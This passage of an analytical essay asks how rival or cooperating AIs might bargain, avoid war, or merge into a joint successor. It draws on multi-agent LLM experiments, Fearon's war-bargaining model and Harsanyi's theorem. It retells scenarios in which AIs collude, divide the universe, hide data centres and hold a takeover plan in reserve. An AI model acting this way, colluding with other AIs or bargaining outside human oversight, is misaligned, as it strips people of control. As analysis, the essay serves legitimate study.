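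*Buridan's ass in coordination games* gives a mathematical example of how two players who want exactly the same thing can fail to coordinate. Each player chooses X or Y. If both choose X, each gets 1, and if both choose Y, each gets some amount u. If they choose differently, both get nothing. They agree in advance to choose Y whenever u is more than 1. Each then makes a slightly inaccurate measurement of u, and they can't talk again before choosing. If u is close to 1, one player may measure 0.99 and choose X while the other measures 1.01 and chooses Y, so both get nothing. They could avoid this by always choosing X, but then they would lose a lot whenever u was large. They could also let one player decide for both, which is an argument for central control, provided that the decision can reach the other player in time.

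In the discussion of *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a practical version of the objection with Dai. Shah had shared the goals of the large companies where he had worked, but their plans were too big and complicated to understand easily, and loyal AIs might have the same trouble.

Dai replied with Hanson's idea of a firm whose divisions run like separate companies, with the chief executive stepping in only on the rare occasions when coordinating them brings a gain. If this works, a firm can always copy what a market does and sometimes do better. Shah pointed out that competition shows which companies perform badly, and that a firm whose divisions had all become monopolies would have no replacement for a bad one. Dai thought separate accounts would show which divisions were losing money. Shah came to agree that agency problems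 are significantly larger than the other problems, though he wasn't sure whether the divisions would become monopolies.

They disagreed more about whether the most efficient arrangement would win. Shah noted that monopolies today often want to merge but the law stops them, and that a country doesn't vanish because its economy is inefficient. Dai thought such a country would gradually lose its influence over the future, and both agreed that military competition would add to the pressure. Dai also recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets. He took this as a warning about using theory to predict the future, as he was doing.

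Another weakness of identical copies is that they make identical mistakes. Suppose three AIs from different developers each overlook a certain kind of fault one time in ten, for unrelated reasons. All three will overlook it only one time in a thousand. Three copies of one AI, given the same evidence, might all overlook it one time in ten. Their owner could train them to think differently, but that would weaken their ability to understand and predict each other, which was part of the reason for using copies.

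### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Experiments with present-day language models provide some evidence on Hanson's point. The agents in a team share a task and have nothing to gain by cheating each other, so if the team still does badly, the cause must be something other than conflicting goals. In these experiments, a "single agent" means one model working through a task step by step, so a company of ten thousand copies would count as a team. Poor results from teams are therefore evidence against Patel's smoothly running company as well as against a market of separate AIs.

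Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their results together. In the others, they took orders from a coordinating agent, debated as equals, or did some of both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. These are the average success rates for the single agent and the best kind of team:

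| Type of task | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

Across the four kinds of team and six benchmarks, the average change was −0.3 per cent. Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The steps in crafting, however, have to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an unnecessary inventory check to another and the crafting to a third,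 and used up its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is a rough tendency, and office work is an exception. Their statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in results, and they ran only 20 tasks per combination on two of the benchmarks. The AI models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. If the tendency holds, stronger models will need teams less for tasks they can already do, though teams may still help on harder ones.

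Other experiments suggest that teams often do well only because they use more computing power. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did as well as teams or better on questions that require linking several facts, when both had the same amount of text to think in. One reason is that a message between agents can't contain more information about the evidence than the evidence itself, and usually contains less. The study's theory predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text or when the team gets more computing power.

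In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), automatic optimisation raised a single agent's success rate by 0.097 and a team's by 0.112, a difference well within what chance could produce. Even with two to three times the computing power, the team only matched the single agent.

Teams have a clearer advantage when there are many possible approaches and agents can build on each other's discoveries. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared teams with agents working independently on 12 tasks. On one task, KDA Chunk Forward, an average team of ten scored 13.1, while the best of a hundred independent agents scored 11.8. This is good evidence that pooling knowledge, one of the gains theorists expect from a merger, can be worth more than a tenfold increase in computing power. But the results varied a lot between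 tasks. On a task about classifying points in a network, twenty teams of five did no better than independent agents, while two teams of fifty both got a perfect score.

Creative work may be another exception. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) found that teams of three or six agents produced more creative ideas than single agents for all three models tested. The comparison used each model's best team arrangement, which favours the teams somewhat.

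Adding agents to a team helps only up to a point. When agents built applications together in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, the text needed for coordination grew faster than the text avoided by sharing the work. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* found that once a team has reached its best size, starting another team works better than adding members. On one task, smaller teams all scored about the same, but a single team of a hundred did badly. These limits resemble those that stop human firms from growing, but they may not last. The agents in the study by Kim and colleagues communicated by sending messages, while Patel expects future copies to exchange their internal representations directly, which would lose less information.

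*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of language models to networks of ordinary computers, which also lose time waiting for slow members and sorting out conflicting versions of the same work. Engineers accept these delays partly because a network can keep running when one machine fails. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Teams did 6.3 to 41.1 per cent worse than their best member could have done alone, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between everyone's views instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did this more. But compromising also made the teams harder to mislead when one member was feeding them bad information.

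## Why would rivals settle instead of fighting?

The agents in those experiments shared a task. Two AIs that want different things could instead fight over the world's computers and factories, as states fight over territory. War between rational leaders is puzzling because both sides would have done better to agree on the outcome in advance and keep the people and cities that the war destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what prevents such agreements. He treated each state as a single rational agent, which is a crude picture of a government but close to how theorists describe an AI with a utility function.

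### What both sides prefer to war

Fearon imagined two players who can keep $100 if they agree on how to divide it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30, such as $31 and $69. Both players would expect to gain from a fight, but they would do better with such a deal. An expected gain on both sides therefore isn't enough to explain a war, though political scientists had often explained wars that way.

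More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c and d be the losses that a war would cause A and B, whoever wins, as fractions of the total at stake. A prefers peace if its share is more than p − c, and B prefers peace if A's share is less than p + d. If c or d is greater than zero and the two sides can divide the total as finely as they like, there is always a division that makes both prefer peace.

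Much of the harm from a war between AIs would probably be damage to the computers and factories they were fighting over. Suppose A would beat B with probability 0.8, and the war would destroy 30 per cent of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. A can expect 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the original total, and B can expect 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Both would therefore do better with a settlement that gives A between 0.56 and 0.86 and B the rest. The width of this range is 0.30, the fraction the war would destroy, whatever A's chance of winning.

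Diminishing returns widen the range of settlements that both AIs prefer to war. If each AI's utility is the square root of its share, war gives A an expected utility of 0.8 × √0.7, or about 0.67, the same as a guaranteed share of about 0.45. For B, war is only as good as a guaranteed share of about 0.03. Both now prefer peace if A gets anything from about 0.45 to 0.97. Fearon pointed out that two sides that dislike risk would prefer some settlements to war even if war destroyed nothing.

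The settlement can still be very unequal. If A would win with probability 0.99 and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, A can expect about 98 per cent of the original total from fighting. B can then hope for between 1 and 2 per cent in a settlement, and a merger on those terms is barely distinguishable from absorption. A might not negotiate at all, because a deal would save at most 1 per cent of the total, and negotiating takes time and reveals information. If B's utility is the square root of its resources, it would accept as little as 0.01 per cent rather than fight.

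Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how a world with several superintelligences could become a singleton through "unification by treaty", which would let them avoid wars and arms races and use the resources of space. It also considers a second technological transition, a later advance large enough to give one of them a decisive advantage over the rest. In the bargaining model, such an advance would push A's chance of winning towards 0.99.

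### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon proposed three reasons why rational leaders might still go to war even if settling is always better for both sides: private information, stakes they can't divide, and promises nobody can enforce.

Private information can prevent a settlement by leading two sides to disagree about who would win. In the $100 example, if each player is certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Smaller disagreements can have the same effect. If A thinks it has a 0.8 probability of winning and B thinks it has a 0.7 probability, A will demand at least 0.56 of the total and B at least 0.49, which add up to 1.05.

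Two rational agents with the same information should agree on each side's chances of winning, so they could resolve a disagreement by telling each other what they know. Fearon's main point was that they often have good reasons not to. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about recent improvements in its own. If Japanese diplomats had announced that their army was strong, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, because a weak country would have said the same. If they had explained how they planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

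A rational agent may also deliberately risk war. Fearon analysed a game in which A makes one final demand without knowing how much damage a war would do to B. Suppose the two are equally likely to win 100 units, and that war would do 10 units of damage to A and anything from 0 to 40 units to B, with every amount equally likely. If A demands 50, B will always accept. But A does better on average by demanding 65. There is a five in eight chance that war would do B more than 15 units of damage, in which case B gives in and A gets 65. Otherwise they fight, and A can expect 50 − 10 = 40. A's average is therefore about 56. B could say that war would do it little damage, but it would say so even if that were false, so A will ignore it. Fearon proved that such claims don't change A's demand or the risk of war in his game.

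AIs might have less trouble with private information than generals do, because they could open their software and records to each other, though they might not be able to trust what they were shown. Some secrets would still lose their value when shared. If A's advantage is a flaw it has found in B's software, B will fix the flaw as soon as A describes it.

The two AIs could build an examiner together to check A's claim. B would commit to giving A a larger share if the examiner confirmed the claim, and the examiner would report only whether it was true. But the examiner would need access to both sides' most sensitive secrets, and each side would have to be sure that the examiner wasn't secretly working for the other. Two AIs that could build such an examiner could probably build a joint successor too.

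Two AIs could also have the same evidence and still disagree about how a war would go, because neither has unlimited time to think about it. Fearon did not count such disagreement as a fully rational cause of war, but he suspected that it was more important in practice than secrets about military strength. If secrets were the main problem, leaders should often conclude from an opponent's stubbornness that it is stronger than they had thought, but he did not know of a clear case where this happened. Superintelligences would presumably reason better than human leaders, but they would be predicting a war fought with new weapons against a new kind of opponent.

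*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. States always have secrets from each other but only occasionally fight, so explaining why a particular dispute led to war is a bit like explaining why a coin landed heads. The same should be true of AIs. Fearon's model explains why they would have a reason to look for a settlement, but it can't predict whether a particular pair will find one.

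### Drawing lots for everything

Some disputes are over things that seem impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon thought indivisible stakes could cause war in principle but found few convincing examples. Governments can usually add a payment or a concession on another issue, and if they can't, they can leave the decision to chance. He noted that Mafia families have apparently avoided fighting over construction contracts by allocating them by lottery.

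An AI's goal could also make it difficult to settle. Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units of resources, and each has a project that is worthless with fewer than 60. Any division leaves at least one of them with nothing it values, and that AI may prefer to fight.

A lottery could be better for both rivals than fighting. Suppose a fight would give A a 40 per cent chance of winning and completing its project and B a 10 per cent chance, with a 50 per cent chance that the war ruins so much that neither can. A lottery that A wins with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 would double each one's chance of success. The winner takes everything and the loser agrees to be deleted. Like the paperclip agent, each accepts the risk of deletion if taking it serves its goal. Both would prefer a lottery to war if A's chance of winning it were anywhere between 40 and 90 per cent. Odds of 80 to 20 keep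 A four times as likely to succeed as B, as it would be in a war.

### Why a settlement can collapse

The lottery is flawed because the loser still has its weapons. In Dai's example, country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9 in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if A loses the roll, it can still go to war and will probably win. B therefore falls with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, compared with 0.9 in an ordinary war, so it has good reason to refuse the roll.

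If B offered to surrender without a roll in return for compensation, the deal would fail for a similar reason. Once A controls B, A can take the compensation back.

These are commitment problems, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because a party can't bind itself to keep it later. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are commitment problems too. If two AIs could enforce the result of a lottery, they would have no need to fight over a prize they couldn't divide.

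Fearon described three situations that cause commitment problems even when both sides know everything about each other. In the first, whoever attacks first gains a large advantage. Two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff face this problem. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep promises going by punishing anyone who breaks one, but a gunslinger can't punish a broken promise if he was killed when the other broke it.

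If two AIs are evenly matched, but whichever strikes first wins with probability 0.8 and the war destroys 30 per cent of resources, each can expect 0.56 of the total from a surprise attack. No division can give both of them that much, because two shares of 0.56 add up to more than the total.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out peace. European leaders in 1914 seem to have believed that the advantage was large, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought such advantages probably narrow the range of workable deals and make other problems harder to solve. First-strike advantages could matter more for AIs if one could disable another's data centres within seconds, and less if each kept copies of itself where the other could not reach them.

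A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but A will have a 90% chance of winning next year because it is improving faster. If B attacks now, it can expect 35 of the 100 units. If it waits, A will have no reason to leave it with more than the 7 units it could expect from fighting next year. A can promise B 40 units forever, but B knows that A will want to renegotiate once it is stronger. B may therefore attack now even if it doesn't expect A to attack, because it would get less from a later settlement than from fighting today.

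In Fearon's full model, the two sides divide the stakes again in every period. Let p₁ be A's chance of winning now and p₂ its chance in all later periods. Let δ be how much B values each period compared with the one before it, and let d be what war would cost B, measured against the value of controlling everything for one period. B attacks at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > d(1 − δ)².

Suppose A and B value each period 0.9 times as much as the one before (δ = 0.9), and a war would set B back by the value of two periods of complete control. B attacks if A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If it will rise only to 0.55, A can prevent war by making large enough concessions in the first period, before it grows stronger.

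German leaders ran a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to keep getting stronger. Fearon suggested that a rising state could sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of its new strength. A rising AI might do this by handing its rival some of its computers. But AIs that could redesign their own software might gain power much faster than states do, which would leave less time to arrange such transfers.

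The remaining situation arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Nearly everything A and B would bargain over is likewise a source of power. If B gives up a tenth of its computers to satisfy A, it will be less able to resist A's next demand.

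Fearon found that this leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession greatly changes each side's chance of winning. That is somewhat reassuring, because AIs could transfer computers a few at a time and adjust the deal as they went. But they could not gradually transfer the world's only advanced chip factory, or a discovery that is useful as soon as the other side has it.

### Handing over to a joint successor

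A joint successor would solve these problems if the AIs could build it. B would no longer depend on a promise from A, because the only system left would have B's share built into its goal. If A was about to pull ahead, A's future growth would belong to the successor too. The country that lost Dai's roll of the die would have no army left to attack with. Even the deletion lottery could work if both AIs gave their resources to a successor built to hold the draw and then serve the winner's goal.

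The handover is dangerous because if A switches itself off a second before B does, B controls everything. The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues includes a plan to avoid this, in which the successor gradually replaces both AIs while each side monitors the other. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight all of its rival's infrastructure as well as the 30 per cent of its own that already runs the successor.

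Suppose each side starts with half the world's AI hardware, and that strength in a fight depends only on how much hardware each has. A side that attacks at the start has 50 units against 50. If it attacks after both sides have switched 30 per cent of their hardware to the successor, it has 35 against 65. Breaking the agreement becomes less attractive with every step, so two AIs that preferred the deal to war at the start should keep preferring it. Either could try to hide some data centres that run its old software, but once most of its infrastructure runs the successor, the successor will use that infrastructure to look for them.

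The handover is riskier for the weaker side. If A starts with 80 units and B with 20, A still has 56 of the 100 units when the replacement is 30 per cent complete. It keeps its majority until it has handed over three eighths of its hardware. A has less to gain from attacking than at the start, but B is vulnerable for longer. B could ask A to go first, and A might agree because it can hand over some hardware and still hold a majority.

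All this assumes that the handover happens at the same rate on both sides, that each can see what the other is doing, and that the successor is what both think it is. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds the cooperation between the scenario's two AIs implausible because one is much more powerful and negotiating would be difficult. Unequal power alone doesn't prevent a deal in Fearon's model, since B would rather have 2 per cent than lose a war. But it reduces what the stronger AI can gain from a deal. If that gain is only 1 per cent of the world's resources, a small amount of difficulty may make fighting the better choice.

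### Bargaining with threats

In these examples, the terms of a settlement depend on what would happen without one. An AI that expects to negotiate can therefore improve its terms by making war worse for the other side.

In the example where A would win with probability 0.8 and war would destroy 30 per cent of resources, one possible compromise is the middle of the range, which gives A 71 per cent and B 29 per cent. Suppose B then builds a weapon that would destroy another 30 per cent in a war without changing who won. A could now expect only 32 per cent from a war and B only 8 per cent, so the range for A becomes 32 to 92 per cent. The middle is now 62 per cent for A and 38 per cent for B. B gains 9 percentage points in the settlement, even though the weapon worsens its own prospects in a war, because A had more to lose.

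If the weapon takes 4 per cent of the world's resources to build, B ends up with about 36 per cent of the original total instead of 29, and A with about 60 instead of 71. A could respond by raising its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.9, which would recover 4 percentage points. Both have a reason to keep arming, and the arms race could use up much of what they would save by not fighting.

They could avoid this by settling early. If both can predict which weapons B would build and what those weapons would do, B can ask for the extra 9 points without building anything. But A could dispute the prediction and say that B's weapon would never work, and B might then build it to prove A wrong.

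A could instead adopt a policy of never paying more because of a threat. If B believes this, it has no reason to build the weapon. But if B builds it anyway, A has to choose between abandoning its policy and risking a war that would destroy 60 per cent of everything. Fearon described a similar choice for states with many possible opponents, which may fight a costly war to avoid a reputation for giving in. Some historians explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A small nation may even fight a war it expects to lose in order to deter other attackers. This motive would be stronger in a world with twenty powerful AIs than in one with two, because two AIs that settle everything between them have no one else to deter.

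### Two fictional settlements

The two stories of AI settlements introduced earlier differ in their assumptions about the bargainers. We can't use them to estimate how likely either deal is, and they are not independent, since people from the AI Futures Project worked on both. But they are detailed enough to show what each kind of deal requires.

In the ending of *AI 2027* where the superpowers keep racing, America relies on an AI called Agent-5 and China on one called DeepCent-2, which has different goals. By 2029 each country has swarms of armed drones, new nuclear missiles, and missile interceptors. The two AIs want to avoid fighting each other, so they propose a joint successor, Consensus-1. They design its hardware and software together, and America replaces Agent-5's chips under international monitoring.

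This deal depends on both AIs having a lot to lose in a war. In early 2028 DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman, while by mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best human minds in every field. If Agent-5 could use that lead to win easily, DeepCent-2's goals would get very little weight in the bargaining model. China's arms build-up makes a more balanced compromise believable.

The deal also requires the AIs to know how to give a new superintelligence exactly the goals they have agreed on. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this is impossible today but will be easy once someone has worked out how to align superintelligences. They argue that an AI that could reliably follow one set of goals could follow a treaty's terms just as well. Finally, both AIs have to be willing to disappear. That makes sense if they care only about outcomes, but not if either also wants to be the one that brings them about.

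*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes two deals. The first, which the story compares to a corporate merger, is between an American AI called Agent-4 and a Chinese AI called Deep-1. Each has something the other needs, since Agent-4 is better at AI research and Deep-1 has access to the computers of DeepCent, the Chinese company that owns it. They combine hundreds of thousands of instances of both AIs into one organisation and spread them through all of DeepCent's work to ensure that neither can betray the other.

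The AIs pool their work and knowledge but keep separate goals and later take separate shares of space, so this falls short of a full merger as the term has been used so far. The arrangement solves the commitment problem by making both AIs depend on the same organisation, but only while each still needs the other. If Deep-1 had learned everything Agent-4 could teach it, it would have had less reason to keep the agreement.

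The second deal adds Elara-3, an AI that serves the United States and its allies. By then Deep-1 has been improved and become Deep-2. Deep-2 and Agent-4 control enough conventional and biological weapons to do enormous damage, but they would probably lose an all-out conflict. At one point they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. Yet the deal gives Deep-2 50 per cent of the universe beyond Earth and Agent-4 25 per cent, while Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 per cent for the people it serves.

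In the story, Elara-3 accepts these terms because it hates the death and destruction a war would cause and would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything. The second reason isn't enough with the utility functions used above. Suppose war carries a 10 per cent chance of takeover, so Elara-3 has a 90 per cent chance of keeping whatever survives. Settling for a quarter of the total is better only if the war would destroy at least around 70 per cent of everything, and square-root utility hardly changes that figure. The terms make more sense if Elara-3 cares much more about the people now on Earth than about distant galaxies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth and are happy to leave it alone, so each side gives up what matters less to it. The terms also show how effective threats can be, because Elara-3's concern for human life gives the other two so much bargaining power.

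These goals are easy to keep apart, so the three AIs can divide space and keep running without blending their goals. This especially suits Elara-3, which reports the negotiations to the White House and could hardly replace itself with a system that gave at least two thirds of its attention to its opponents' goals. Dai's worry that a corrigible AI could not merge with one that isn't corrigible applies to a joint successor, but dividing territory may avoid the problem.

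If all three AIs are to be kept, someone has to enforce their agreement. In this story that is Consensus-1, which must run on most of the world's AI chips. These have to be new chips that can't run anything else, and the AIs expect it to take nearly a year to make enough of them. For the first few months, governments shut down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, and hope that undeclared computers make up less than 5 per cent of the total. The first new chips are ready by the spring, and the data centres gradually reopen over the rest of the year. Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to return to their plan for a takeover if the treaty fails. Even after Consensus-1 is running, they are not entirely sure they have built the division of space into its goals, and they find out only decades later, when they leave for their shares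 of space.

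## What would a merged system aim for?

Two AIs that agree to build a joint successor still have to decide what it should maximise. Dai proposed a weighted average of their utility functions. The main argument for that formula is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 to defend utilitarianism. He showed that if a society and its members all make rational choices under uncertainty, and the society respects whatever its members unanimously prefer, then the society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

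### Harsanyi's theorem

Applied to the paperclip agent, the staple agent and their successor, the theorem has three assumptions:

1. All three follow expected utility theory. They can compare any two gambles, and their preferences never go in circles. Adding the same chance of some third outcome to two gambles doesn't change which one they prefer, and no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
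2. If both agents consider one gamble at least as good as another, so does the successor. If one of them also strictly prefers it, the successor does too. Economists call this the Pareto condition.
3. Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a short proof about two people who like different fruit. The same proof works for a paperclip agent and a staple agent that want steel. The baseline is a poor outcome, such as one paperclip and one staple, where everyone's utility is set at 0. Two gambles each depend on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives both agents a shipment of steel and tails leaves both at the baseline. In the second, heads gives only the paperclip agent its shipment and tails gives only the staple agent its shipment. Each agent has an even chance of the same shipment in both gambles, so each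 is indifferent between them. By the Pareto condition, the successor is indifferent too.

For the successor, half the utility of supplying both agents must therefore equal half the utility of supplying only the first plus half the utility of supplying only the second. Doubling everything shows that the utility of supplying both is the sum of the other two. When a decision affects only the paperclip agent, the successor has to rank the options as that agent does, so its utility there is the agent's own utility multiplied by some constant. The same is true of the staple agent. The successor's utility function is then

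w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the agents' utility functions and the constants w₁ and w₂ are their bargaining weights.

Philosophers have disputed both the Pareto condition and expected utility theory as principles of ethics. A society that cares about equality might prefer the first gamble, because the second is certain to leave someone with almost nothing. This objection has less force against a contract between AIs. The paperclip agent cares only about paperclips, not about whether the staple agent does equally well, and neither agent has a reason to sign a contract if another would suit both better. Another common objection is that utility numbers may not measure well-being, but two AIs can write a contract using utility numbers that don't measure well-being.

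Versions of the result also hold under somewhat weaker assumptions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proved that if a group's utility function violates the Pareto conditions only up to some limit, it differs from a weighted sum by no more than half that limit. A party may also be unable to compare some outcomes, in which case a set of utility functions describes it better than a single one. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) found that the group's preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) added a principle for cases where some members reserve judgment, under which every combination of the members' possible utility functions has a matching weighted sum.

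None of these theorems specifies the weights. They show that some weights exist, and leave the parties to negotiate them.

### Dividing the steel

Suppose the paperclip agent brings 60 tonnes of steel to the merger and the staple agent brings 40. Each tonne can make one unit of either product. Bargaining weights of 0.6 and 0.4 seem like the obvious terms.

If both agents have linear utilities, so that the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first, the successor maximises 0.6P + 0.4S. Each tonne adds 0.6 as paperclips and 0.4 as staples, so the successor makes 100 units of paperclips and no staples. The staple agent would have done better to keep its 40 tonnes and not merge.

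If both utilities are logarithmic, the successor divides the steel in proportion to the weights, as it did in the earlier example with weights of ¾ and ¼. An extra tonne now adds 0.6/P if made into paperclips and 0.4/S if made into staples, and these are equal when P is 60 and S is 40.

Changing the weights doesn't help the linear agents. The paperclip agent gets everything if its weight is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. At exactly 0.5, the successor is indifferent between all possible splits, including 60/40 and 100/0. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, because the 60/40 split maximises the equally weighted sum, but so does every other split.

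The difficulty comes from the shape of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither party can gain unless the other loses. For the linear agents this frontier is a straight line, so maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities can select only one end or the whole line. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* lists this among the problems a practical negotiation method would have to solve, and suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves.

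For example, the contract could require the successor to maximise P + S + 0.06 log P + 0.04 log S. The tiny logarithmic terms break the tie at exactly 60/40. But this contract is fragile, because if someone finds a way to get 1 per cent more paperclips from each tonne, the successor will put about 96 per cent of the steel into paperclips. The purely logarithmic contract doesn't have this problem, because getting more paperclips from each tonne adds the same constant to the total however the successor divides the steel.

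Two linear agents would be safer with a contract that states the division itself, such as "use at least 40 tonnes for staples". They could also hold a lottery that gives the paperclip agent a 60 per cent chance of getting all the steel. Each would value that lottery exactly as much as the 60/40 split.

They may not need either device if some of their resources are better suited to one goal and some to the other. Suppose that 60 of the tonnes are soft steel, which makes twice as many paperclips as staples, and the other 40 are hard steel, which makes twice as many staples as paperclips. The successor then uses the soft steel for paperclips and the hard steel for staples as long as the weight on paperclips is between one third and two thirds. The parties could agree on any weight in that range without changing what the successor does.

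To judge a deal, a party therefore has to consider both its own bargaining weight and what the successor would do with that weight, which depends on both parties' utility functions and on what the successor can make. If the successor will invent new ways of making things, the parties have to work this out for technologies that don't exist yet.

### Choosing the weights

The weights also mean nothing until the parties have put their utility functions on a common scale. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, we can find an agent's utilities by offering it gambles. If you are indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of your favourite or least favourite fruit, strawberries are halfway between them on your scale. An agent with logarithmic utility values 10 paperclips as much as an even chance of 1 or 100. But these choices fix only the relative spacing between outcomes. The zero and the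 unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A paperclip agent with the utility function 10 log P makes the same choices as one with log P. But if the parties write 10 log P into a contract with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor would maximise 6 log P + 0.4 log S and use about 94 per cent of the steel for paperclips. One remedy is to set each agent's utility at 0 for what it would have without a deal and at 1 for the best result it could hope for. Other reference points would give different results, so the parties could end up arguing about which to use.

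The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that doesn't depend on the units. Let u and v be the two parties' utilities under a deal, and let d and e be their utilities if the talks fail. Nash's solution is the point on the frontier that maximises the product of their gains:

(u − d)(v − e).

Multiplying one party's utility function by ten multiplies every possible product by ten, so the same deal still has the largest product. In the earlier example, AI A had 40 units alone, B had 60, and together they could produce 130. If both have linear utilities, Nash's solution splits the gain of 30 equally, so A gets 55 and B gets 75.

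Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky later proposed a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than it would be alone. A and B could each gain at most 30, so each gets half of that, or 15, and the result is again 55 and 75.

The two solutions differ if A has no use for more than 50 units. A can now gain at most 10, while B can still gain 30. Nash's solution gives A the full 50 units and B 80. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 47.5 and B 82.5, so that both get three quarters of their maximum gain. A would therefore prefer Nash's solution, and B the other. Nash wanted a rule whose answer wouldn't change when the parties lost options they weren't going to choose anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted a rule that would never leave a party worse off because its own opportunities had improved. No rule can always meet both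 requirements if it must also treat the parties alike, leave no possible gain unused and give the same answer whatever scale each party's gains are measured on.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions both give a smaller share to a party with diminishing returns. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility is the square root of its share, and B's is linear. Nash's solution gives A about 33 units, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 38. A gets less than half because the first few units matter most to it, so it is less willing to risk a breakdown for a larger share.

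To make a successor choose Nash's split in this case, the contract would have to give A a bargaining weight of 0.92 and B a weight of 0.08, even though A gets only a third of the resources. A needs the larger weight because its utility runs from 0 to 10 on this scale, while B's runs from 0 to 100. The parties would do better to agree on the outcome first and then calculate the weights that produce it.

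Both rules also start from what each party would have without a deal, so each party has a reason to exaggerate its alternatives, or to improve them by arming itself, as B did. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* treats honest reporting as one of the harder unsolved problems, because a party might also misstate its utility function or its beliefs.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

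The theorem depends on the assumption that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, shows what happens when they disagree. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole, whatever its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

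If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but a robot with fixed weights won't make it. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever the colour. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. At exactly one third and two thirds, where the robot's options tie, Critch found that either Alice or Bob always does worse than with the bet.

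To derive a rule that does work, start before the successor has seen anything. The parties can randomise between plans, so the set of results they can achieve has no dents in it, and a straight line can touch its frontier at any point. This means that every Pareto-optimal plan maximises

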